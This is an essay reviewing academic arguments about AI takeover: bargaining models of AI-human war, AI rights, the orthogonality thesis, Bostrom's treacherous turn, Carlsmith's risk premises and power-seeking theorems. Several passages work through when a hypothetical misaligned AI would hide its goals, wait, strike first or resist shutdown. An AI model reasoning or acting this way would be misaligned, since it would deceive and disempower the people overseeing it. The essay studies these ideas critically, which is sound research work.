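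### War as a failed bargain

Machines whose interests conflicted with people's might still not fight them. Most conflicts end without war, because war destroys some of what the two sides want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), therefore asks what could prevent AI and humanity from reaching a deal. He uses the bargaining model of war, which political scientists such as James Fearon developed to explain wars between states. He considers AI systems with roughly human powers, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to plan around what others will do. He sets aside much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, and much stronger ones because they would have almost no reason to bargain with people.

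Suppose that the two sides dispute resources worth 100. If they fight, the AI side wins everything with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. They can then expect the following from war:

- AI side: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- Humanity: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

The AI side prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50. Humanity prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 30, so the AI side must get less than 70. Every settlement that gives the AI side between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. The width of this range, 20, is the total cost of the war. If the AI side's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would move up to between 70 and 90. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* states the general result that as long as war is costly, some settlements are better for both sides, whatever the odds.

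Goldstein assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If *p* is the AI side's chance of winning, it expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and humanity expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.2, these come to 48 and 32 out of 100, so the AI side's share in a settlement must lie between 48 and 68. The upper limit is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). His preprint mistakenly gives it as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the share humanity must keep.

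Even if there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to war, they may still fight. One reason is that they may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI side has discovered secret weaknesses in the power grid, and its real chance of winning is 0.85. It now expects 75 from war. People still think its chance is 0.6, so they will concede no more than 70, and no settlement satisfies both. The AI side could announce that it is stronger than people think, but a weaker AI side would make the same announcement to get a better deal. It could prove its claim by revealing the weaknesses, but then people would repair the grid.

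With these costs, the range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI, because nobody knows how to convert test scores into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. He recognizes that both sides might still make the same uncertain prediction. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. Those people would put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to offer anything.

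A deal can also fail when both sides agree on the odds of winning but know they are about to change. Suppose that the 100 consists of ten years of resources, worth 10 a year, and that everyone knows the AI side's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.95 after the first year. A deal that gives the AI side 60 and people 40 would be better for both than fighting now. But after a year there would be 90 left, and the AI side could expect 0.95 × 90 − 10 = 75.5 from fighting for it. It would demand at least that much, leaving people no more than 14.5. Even if people received all 10 in the first year, they would end up with at most 24.5, less than the 30 they can expect from fighting at once. The AI side would willingly promise them 40, but they attack because they have no way to hold it to that promise.

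People start the war in this example. A machine that foresaw their attack would have a reason to strike first, even if it preferred peace. Goldstein expects AI to gain power in this way because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to improve AI. Sudden gains are the most dangerous, since rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their deal if power shifts gradually. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

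Some disputes are hard to settle because a concession changes each side's power in every later negotiation. A machine would be weaker if it accepted an off-switch, and stronger if people allowed it to improve itself a little. A war would also be hard to limit once it had begun. Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating a state for AI systems in a place such as Antarctica, to give the two sides a border they could both recognize.

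The model assumes that AI systems act as one side, but it is unclear why a bookkeeping program and a military drone would have a common cause. Goldstein imagines AI systems organizing gradually, from strikes at companies to shared funds, police forces and taxes. They might also fight a guerrilla war without any government. In a forum comment, he acknowledges that he discusses this problem without resolving it. If coordination is difficult, people could try to keep it that way, and he suggests building AI systems that have a wide range of designs and think in very different ways.

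A war of this kind would not have to be a revolt, because parties to a bargain need only goals and the ability to plan. But Goldstein also thinks that existing states may well enslave AI systems, which would give the systems a powerful incentive to start a civil war. If slavery is bad for these systems, treating them better might do more to keep the peace than improving weapons.

### Rights as a means to peace

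The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose such a change in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that present law is likely to trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Attacking here means trying to destroy the other side or disempower it permanently. The following payoffs are illustrative, but they have the right structure. Humanity's payoff comes first in each box.

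| | AIs leave people alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AIs alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AIs hold back, people get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AIs attack, people get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. People do better by attacking in either case, and so do the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

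Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AIs some of the legal rights that corporations already have, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* explains that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would have little effect. The economic rights are supposed to work by allowing people and AIs to trade with each other repeatedly, in small exchanges that benefit both. If an AI can own what it earns and enforce a contract, it has something to gain from peace. Suppose that continuing trade adds 2 to each side's payoff as long as neither attacks:

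| | AIs leave people alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AIs alone** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking a peaceful partner now brings 4, while trading with it brings 5. If each side expects peace, neither has a reason to attack. But if one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking. In this example, rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and the outcome depends on whether the two sides trust each other not to attack. Small exchanges help because neither side loses much if the other cheats once.

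The main objection to giving AIs rights is that it would strengthen the more dangerous side. An AI with property could buy computers, hire people and pay for more copies of itself. Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread. He also warns that AIs may take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion and so persuade governments to grant them rights. Corporations already have legal rights, but this precedent does not fully answer the main objection, because human directors run corporations.

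The bargaining model makes the objection more serious. In the ten-year example, people attacked because they expected the AI side's chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.95. Property rights could cause such a rise, so a reform meant to encourage peace might give people a reason to attack before it took effect. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would be safer if something else, such as a cap on AI capabilities, kept the balance of power from changing quickly. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities in his work on war.

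Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the stronger side. Hendrycks doubts that people would have much to offer far more capable AIs. In another comment, Goldstein says this depends partly on whether people keep a comparative advantage in producing some goods, meaning that they give up less of other goods to produce them than AIs do. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person one and a half reports for each meal, both gain, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

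But the AI might do better still by taking the land and electricity that keep the person alive and using them to write another thousand reports. Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no trade, but not that it is better than conquest. The case for rights is strongest while AIs are about as powerful as people, because conquest would then take a lot of resources and people would still have a lot to sell. It is much weaker if AIs become far more powerful.

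A defender of rights can reply that AIs would also trade with one another, and would not want to undermine the property law they all relied on. This might restrain them, but only if they treated people as members of the same legal system. European settlers, for example, respected one another's property but still took land from the people who already lived there.

### Whether to make willing servants

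Instead of giving machines a reason to keep the peace, people could try to make machines that want to serve, much as breeders have done with dogs. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating artificial servants who want to do their work, even if they count as persons. Adam Bales has argued that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

If the design worked, it would remove the grievance. A machine that enjoyed laundry as much as people enjoy music would have no reason to want to be freed from it. But its makers would have to be sure that the desire was real and would last, and a machine that only pretended to enjoy laundry would be hard to tell from one that did. Even without a grievance, a machine that really did enjoy laundry could cause trouble if its goals were misaligned, for instance by stopping its owner from doing his own.

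Whether it would be right to create such a machine is a separate question. One argument in favour is that nobody chooses their initial desires. People evolved to want to care for their children, and enjoying that care does not make them slaves. The machine would also not have existed without its desire to serve, so its makers would not have deprived it of a freer life.

The argument seems less convincing when the servants are human. If a company created people from edited cells so that they would grow up wanting only to clean its offices, they would be happy in their work and would not otherwise have existed. Many of us would still think that the company had wronged them by deciding, for its own profit, what they would care about all their lives. Anyone who defends artificial servants but condemns this company has to explain the difference. It can't be only that the cleaners have interests,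 because machines that could literally revolt would also have interests, without which they would have no grievance to remove, and so people could wrong them too.

Makers could instead give a machine a liking for its work and leave it free to reconsider and quit. This would partly answer the objection about autonomy, since the machine could come to want something else. It would also bring back some of the danger, because the machine could come to oppose its owner. A right to quit would be of little use to a machine that could not own anything or work for anyone else, so it would probably also need some of the economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

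## Sudden takeover by an agent with misaligned goals

The best-known argument for AI takeover concerns a machine devoted to work that isn't quite what people wanted. If people were in the way, such a machine could be harder to deal with than one that resented its work, which might settle for better terms. To take over, the devoted machine would have to hold on to its goal, hide it for as long as hiding was useful, and win a conflict with people.

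### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It has nothing against people, but they use land and metal that could go into paperclips, and they might reduce its output by switching it off or changing its goal.

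A machine with a limited goal can still seek unlimited resources if it pursues every small increase in its chance of success. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) retells an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers to prove one mathematical conjecture. The machine needs only a single proof, but leaving any field to farmers would slightly lower its chance of finding one.

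*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model of the paperclip story in which catastrophe comes when the machine spends enough on gaining power to take what others own. If it could make paperclips only from what it owned or bought, it would just buy an unusually large amount of steel. In the model, it has to start with the weakest people and use their resources to overpower stronger ones, so the strong might have a chance to stop it early if they noticed and cared.

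Bostrom also explains why nobody could talk such a machine out of its goal. An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. Someone who cares about you would refuse a pill that made him want to hurt you. Bostrom presents this as good news, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly. By the same reasoning, one that starts out with a mistaken goal will resist attempts to correct it.

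Bostrom (2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is meant to answer the many people who react to the story by thinking that anything clever enough to conquer the world would be too clever to care only about paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve any end.

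Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind pain that will come on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man may still be very good at making sure his pain falls on a Tuesday.

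The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if some moral beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, a very intelligent machine might never form those beliefs, or might have a desire strong enough to override them.

The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and a mind's being possible is no reason to expect it. As Bales and colleagues report, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that safety will depend on the goals future systems actually have, which human intentions, training methods and training materials will probably constrain. Bostrom also claims that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. The argument for takeover relies on something like this claim, which is much less secure than the thesis. It is an odd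 fit for language models, which learn a great deal about human concerns from human writing, whether or not they come to share them.

A strange goal would lead to a takeover only if power helped to achieve it. The argument therefore relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. How strong that reason is remains in dispute.

### The treacherous turn

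A machine designed to make paperclips would make very few if it revealed its plans while people could still switch it off, so it would do better to be helpful for a while. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls what may follow the *treacherous turn*. A system cooperates while it is weak, then strikes once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Its goal stays the same throughout, and its behavior changes because it is now more likely to succeed.

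Suppose that obeying people forever is worth 1 to the machine, a successful takeover is worth 100, and a failed attempt, after which people destroy it, is worth 0. If an attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, it is worth 0.5, and the machine obeys. Once the chance rises above 1%, an attempt is worth more than permanent obedience. But if the chance is 20% today and will be 90% in ten years, an attempt is worth 20 now and 90 then, so the machine waits and goes on obeying.

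Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cautions that deception of this kind is fairly specific behaviour. The system has to care about what happens after its makers release it, it has to gain enough from release, and the makers have to miss the deception even though they will probably be looking for it. He adds that a system might keep behaving well long after its release, until something changes the odds, such as social disorder caused by other misaligned systems.

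The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, that the debate has focused too much on abrupt takeovers. An AI that does not age could spend decades gaining trust and working its way into power grids, finance, health care and supply chains, until people depended on it so much that they could hardly resist. It may already control nearly everything by the time it makes its final move. This is the patient plot from the grid of speeds and aims.

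Waiting is also risky, even for a machine that never ages, because its owners may replace it. Suppose that in the example above there is a 20% chance each year that the owners swap the machine for a newer one with other goals. It then has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years, and the plan to wait is worth about 10 instead of 90. An attempt today, worth 20, becomes the better choice, although it has an 80% chance of failing. Frequent replacement might therefore lead misaligned machines to attempt a takeover early, when they are likely to fail, which would be dangerous but would at least warn people.

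The trick would not work on a machine whose successors shared its goal. Bostrom observes that software that can copy itself exactly has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and he tries to turn the worry into premises to which people can attach numbers. He puts less weight than many earlier writers on an explosion of capability or on one system that dominates the world. His premises concern what he calls APS systems, which combine three properties:

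- Advanced capability: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

In 2023 the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely the same premises were to be true. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

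| By 2070: | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 25% |
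| This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's premise about incentives can be true even if nobody wants the danger. In his sense, there are incentives to make flammable tables if people will buy tables and flammable ones are the only kind anyone can make.

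The premise about difficulty rests partly on how training can go wrong. In the boat race, the designers rewarded the wrong thing. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places without monsters. Carlsmith expects faults like these to be common in APS systems. He still gives the premise only a 40% probability, because makers need a system to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, and because he expects ordinary testing to expose many faults.

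A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human power. Carlsmith thinks people might respond to smaller disasters by recalling products, passing laws and signing treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. He fears these responses might fail if AI capabilities rose very fast, or if careful developers kept falling behind careless ones.

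Multiplying his probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

so he originally put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. A revision of that size does not take a great change of mind. Raising the premise about difficulty from 40% to 80% would be enough by itself to double the total. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had already found the original figure too low, since it amounts to being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen.

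Multiplying many probabilities together can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so an argument looks weaker the more steps it is divided into. Someone who gives 90% to each of six premises ends up with 53%. Catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith regards estimates based on the premises as lower bounds. But someone who estimates the probability of the conclusion directly can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. The superforecasters' direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their separate answers.

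The superforecasters think it more likely than Carlsmith does that people will reach the point where dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones. Their probabilities for the top three rows multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. From that point on, they give about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and he gives about 25%. So the disagreement is mainly about whether people would contain the machines, and much less about whether they would build them. Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He also regards the last row as largely a matter of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority.

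### Whether a clever machine would reconsider

The philosophers Müller and Cannon accuse the argument for takeover of using the word "intelligence" in two senses. As Bales and colleagues present the charge, it goes roughly like this:

1. The orthogonality thesis may be true of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends.
2. A machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them.
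3. A highly capable machine with that ability would seek rational and ethical coherence, and so might not keep an arbitrary goal.
4. So the orthogonality thesis is not true of the machines that would be dangerous.

If this is right, no machine that cared only about paperclips would be capable of conquering the world.

Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. A colonel planning a coup has to keep reconsidering his plans, but he doesn't have to question his ambition. It is hard to see why a machine would have to question its goals either.

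Reflection also needs a standard to judge by. If a machine judges worth only by the number of paperclips, it will conclude on reflection that paperclips are worth making. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. As it gets more intelligent, it gets better at losing, but it does not come to see that it ought to win, even after it has learned what people mean by "ought".

Müller and Cannon could answer that a mind with a single measure of worth is not generally intelligent. They may be right about what "intelligent" means, but Bostrom had already allowed for this. He says there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, but a machine could lack the ability to grasp them and still be a superb planner. People would have reason to fear such a machine whether or not it counted as intelligent.

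Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against a machine whose goals are less orderly. A system that has learned from human writing might end up with many half-formed, conflicting goals, some of them decent. It could then use some of its goals to evaluate others. Bostrom himself lists circumstances in which an agent would choose to change its final goals, for instance to become a partner whom others can trust. Reflection might improve such a machine's goals, but it might also lead the machine to settle on worse ones, and Müller and Cannon would need a further argument to rule that out.

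### Goals stated in ordinary language

The language model that moved the customer records overnight had received its task in a sentence. Designers can also build agents that keep their goals, observations and plans in ordinary language, by connecting a language model to a memory. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that such *language agents* reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Bales (2024) cites them in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* for the possibility that language models make it easier to give AI systems desirable goals.

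Agents built on language models are appealing because they seem to avoid several of these problems. Bales and colleagues compare a dangerous AI to the god who granted King Midas's wish literally, leaving him to starve among his gold. A language model trained on such stories can infer that someone who orders paperclips for an office does not want the office turned into paperclips. Its designers also do not have to translate their wishes into a score, which is the step that went wrong in the boat race. The agent's goal is a sentence that anyone can read and rewrite, rather than a leftover of training like the preference for shields. And since the agent writes down its plans, it would have to either record a plot against people or carry it out without notes.

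The most direct reply is that someone can understand what people want without wanting it too, the way a swindler does with his victims. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about AI in general, noting that a system may know perfectly well what we wanted and still not do it.

The system also may not act on the goal written in its memory. Training may have given the underlying model habits that aren't written there, as the episode with the password suggests. Bad rewards and wrong lessons in the model's training can therefore still affect how the agent behaves.

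Written plans are a safeguard only if the system follows them. Developers would also have to keep this design even if machines that reasoned in a form humans could not read were faster or cheaper. Carlsmith warns that, without strong coordination, developers who accept such disadvantages for the sake of safety will fall behind those who do not.

Language agents make it much less likely that a machine would cause a global catastrophe by taking an order too literally. They offer less protection against the treacherous turn, in which the machine understands the order but has different goals. If language agents halved the probability of Carlsmith's premise about difficulty, his original estimate of the total risk would fall from about 5% to about 2.6%. That would be a real gain in safety, but people alarmed by a 5% risk would probably still worry about one of 2.6%.

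### From powerful machines to powerless people

Bales shows that machines could gain power without people losing it. Power can mean *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, or *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gets rich and so gains power-to, while everyone else gains healthier lives. The usual reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern money and technology, which are forms of power-to. To conclude from these that people must lose out, one has to conflate the two meanings or fill in the missing steps.

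Bales distinguishes three harms that people might suffer. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. An honourable basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the players consent and the coach uses the power for their good. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good daily lives, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

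People could suffer one of these without the others. Suppose AI systems left the Earth to humanity and built their own civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People might live well and govern themselves, yet have no say in what happened across nearly all of the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment. Anyone who would be content with the Earth, and who thinks disempowerment might take this form, has a reason to give the last of Carlsmith's premises a probability well below 95%.

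An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where a system is strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance. If AI improves smoothly, some systems will presumably pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, since any system able to control humanity might already have no use for people and nothing to fear from them.

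Inside the zone, the AI would also have to gain more from force than from trade. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) casts doubt on this even for a superintelligence that is misaligned, greedy and much stronger than people. Its reasoning is similar to that of a raider who plans to return. Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain a year as long as the farmers can keep 40. A raider who takes everything gets 100 sacks once, and then the village starves. One who takes 60 sacks a year has 120 after two harvests and can keep collecting. In the paper's model, a sufficiently patient superintelligence goes further and pays people in advance for the goods it would otherwise steal, and humanity avoids catastrophe.

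Unlike Yampolskiy's machine, which patience makes more dangerous, this one is gentler when it is patient, at least while it seeks what people produce and not the land they live on. Bales treats acquiring resources as a separate route to disempowerment because it doesn't depend on whether people are useful or threatening. A machine that gathered land, metal and energy for its own purposes could leave people with too little to live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, gave the extreme form of this worry in 2008, when he wrote that people are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

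How many resources an AI system would take depends on how broad its goal is. A trading program that has to advise on one trade within the next minute needs very few, while one that has to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could find a use for all of them. Bales thinks radical disempowerment becomes plausible mainly if some systems have such broad goals, although he grants that many systems with modest goals could together strip people of resources. He considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk.

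### The strongest version

Bales accepts that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if machines become radically more capable than people and pursue power without limit for the sake of broad goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, think that this is what to expect. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its conclusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the reasoning of people who hold this kind of view, which comes to something like this:

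1. If people switch on a superintelligence before they have solved the problem of alignment, they will never be able to regain control of it or change its goals.
2. Most of the goals that it might have will require enormous material resources, such as energy and computing infrastructure, and it might cover the surface of the planet with data centres to get them.
3. Human beings could not survive this.

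On this view, it makes little difference who builds the machine, because a careful company that has not solved alignment would build one as deadly as a reckless company would.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that neither switching off a superintelligence nor denying it weapons and supplies is a promising safeguard. Such a system would probably obtain resources without human help, might gain access to weapons by hacking, and would prepare for a shutdown before anyone attempted one. Bostrom thought in 2003 that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate only through text might persuade its handlers to let it out.

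But being cleverer helps only if there is a winning move to find. A grandmaster who has lost his queen and both rooks can see the checkmate coming and will still lose to a decent club player. People sometimes argue that the fate of chimpanzees lies in human hands because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. He also notes that people can shape the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out. A machine trying to take over might need computers, money, factories and time, and it would have to get them either without anyone noticing or without anyone being able to object.

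The strongest version is hard to dismiss because, on that version, people would get no second attempt. Engineers usually make things safe by studying failures. Carlsmith counts on this when he expects "warning shots", such as systems that steal money or seize infrastructure before people contain them. A defender of the strongest version can reply that these failures would come from machines that acted too early, and that the lessons from them might not stop a machine that waited.

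Much therefore depends on how much more capable each generation of machines is than the last. If the improvements are small, the last machine to try to take over and fail will be much like the first that could succeed, so what people learned from the failure would help them deal with the more capable machine. Bostrom thought that the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days. In that case, people could go straight from machines too weak to attempt a takeover to one too strong to stop, with no failed attempts to learn from.

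## Whether almost any goal is a reason to seek power

The argument for a sudden takeover depends on the claim that machines with very different goals would share a reason to gain power over people. If only a few odd goals gave a machine that reason, developers could avoid them, but if nearly all goals do, a developer who gets a goal slightly wrong can't count on the mistake being harmless.

### Three claims about power

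Bostrom defines instrumental convergence in two steps. Some things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, and so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two steps and adds a third claim, which he thinks the takeover argument needs. Applied to power, the claims are:

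1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

One can accept the first claim and reject the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

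Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. He warns that people blur this distinction when they say that a machine "will be incentivised" to acquire resources. Some reply that a superintelligence could acquire them with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the machine's desires. He is right that what counts as a downside depends on what the machine wants, but a more capable machine will also tend to need less time and fail less often, whatever it wants.

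Thorstad's third claim is stronger than the takeover argument requires. It concerns a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's premises require only that some systems seek power on that scale. If each of 100 independently developed systems had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. A system that did would still have to defeat people and perhaps the other systems. But anyone who argues this way needs a reason to accept the 1% figure, which instrumental convergence was supposed to provide.

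### A theorem about the off switch

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that seems to support the second claim, and several later theorems build on it. In a simple example of the main idea, a machine can either shut itself down permanently or stay on and spend the rest of its existence making tea, sorting letters or watering plants. We don't know which of these four outcomes the machine prefers, but if each is equally likely, there is a three in four chance that it has to stay on to get the one it prefers.

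The theorem holds even if some outcomes are more likely than others to be the machine's favourite. Suppose the machine values shutdown at 3, tea at 2, letters at 1 and plants at 0, and therefore shuts down. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the machine can get its favourite outcome only by staying on. Whatever numbers we start with, at least as many of the assignments favour staying on as favour shutting down.

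Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well a machine could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. As Thorstad presents it, the formula is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the machine can expect if it starts in state *s* and always makes the best choice, and γ discounts later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. If the reward for each outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one random reward, and staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three.

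A machine that wants to make tea and one that wants to save whales have the same reason to stay on, but that reason doesn't involve people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that machines that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense, but they offer little argument for this. Thorstad thinks their result about shutdown bears on a later stage of the takeover argument, because a machine that already wanted to disempower people would be harder to stop if it were reluctant to shut down. A machine that wants to stay on could do so by being useful, as most software does, without disarming the people who could switch it off.

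Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose engineers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a place the machine can enter but never leave. There it can count any one of nine kinds of animal, such as sheep or goats. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so entering it is best in nine cases out of twelve. If this kind of counting predicted behaviour, engineers could make machines safe by adding more animals. But if a sensible machine would treat all the animals as much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do, and so is the earlier figure of three in four.

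The second answer seems right, and it suggests a better argument for expecting machines to avoid shutdown. A machine whose goal was to fetch coffee would stay out of Dreamland, however many animals there were to count, because Dreamland has no coffee. It would likewise avoid shutdown because, as Stuart Russell points out, a machine cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. This argument requires no counting. It assumes only that the machine's goal is to get something done in the world, which is usually why people build machines. But it gives the machine a reason to survive only until it has served the coffee.

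Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about any particular machine by shuffling values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to distribute those numbers, 18 rank a crime highest, the same three in four as with the off switch. This doesn't show that Thorstad was lucky to turn out harmless, because his values were not assigned at random. The same is true of a machine that can learn about morality and whose makers train it reasonably well.

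A defender of the theorem can say that although training is not a lottery, its results are uncertain, so we should start with what most possible goals would favour and then adjust for what we know about training. That is reasonable if there is a natural way to count possible goals, but the animals in Dreamland suggest that there may not be one.

### Machines with random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, gets her desires at random, and asks what she would probably do. Her desires concern whole ways the world could turn out, including what she does. He assumes that we have no reason to expect her to like one such world more than another. He also assumes that she is as likely to like a world more than average as to like it less by the same amount, and that knowing how much she likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes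 the rest.

If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a power station. If all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

Gallow does find three biases. In a forum comment, Gallow explains that a bias towards an act only means that Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked among her options at random. She may still be unlikely to choose it.

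Gallow's hypothetical agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, at least if her desires follow a bell curve. A gamble over many outcomes mixes ones she likes with ones she dislikes, so its value is usually close to the average. An act with a certain outcome is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, she chooses the least chancy act about 38% of the time and the chanciest about 29%. This bias is hard to connect to a takeover, since a war against humanity would leave a great deal to chance.

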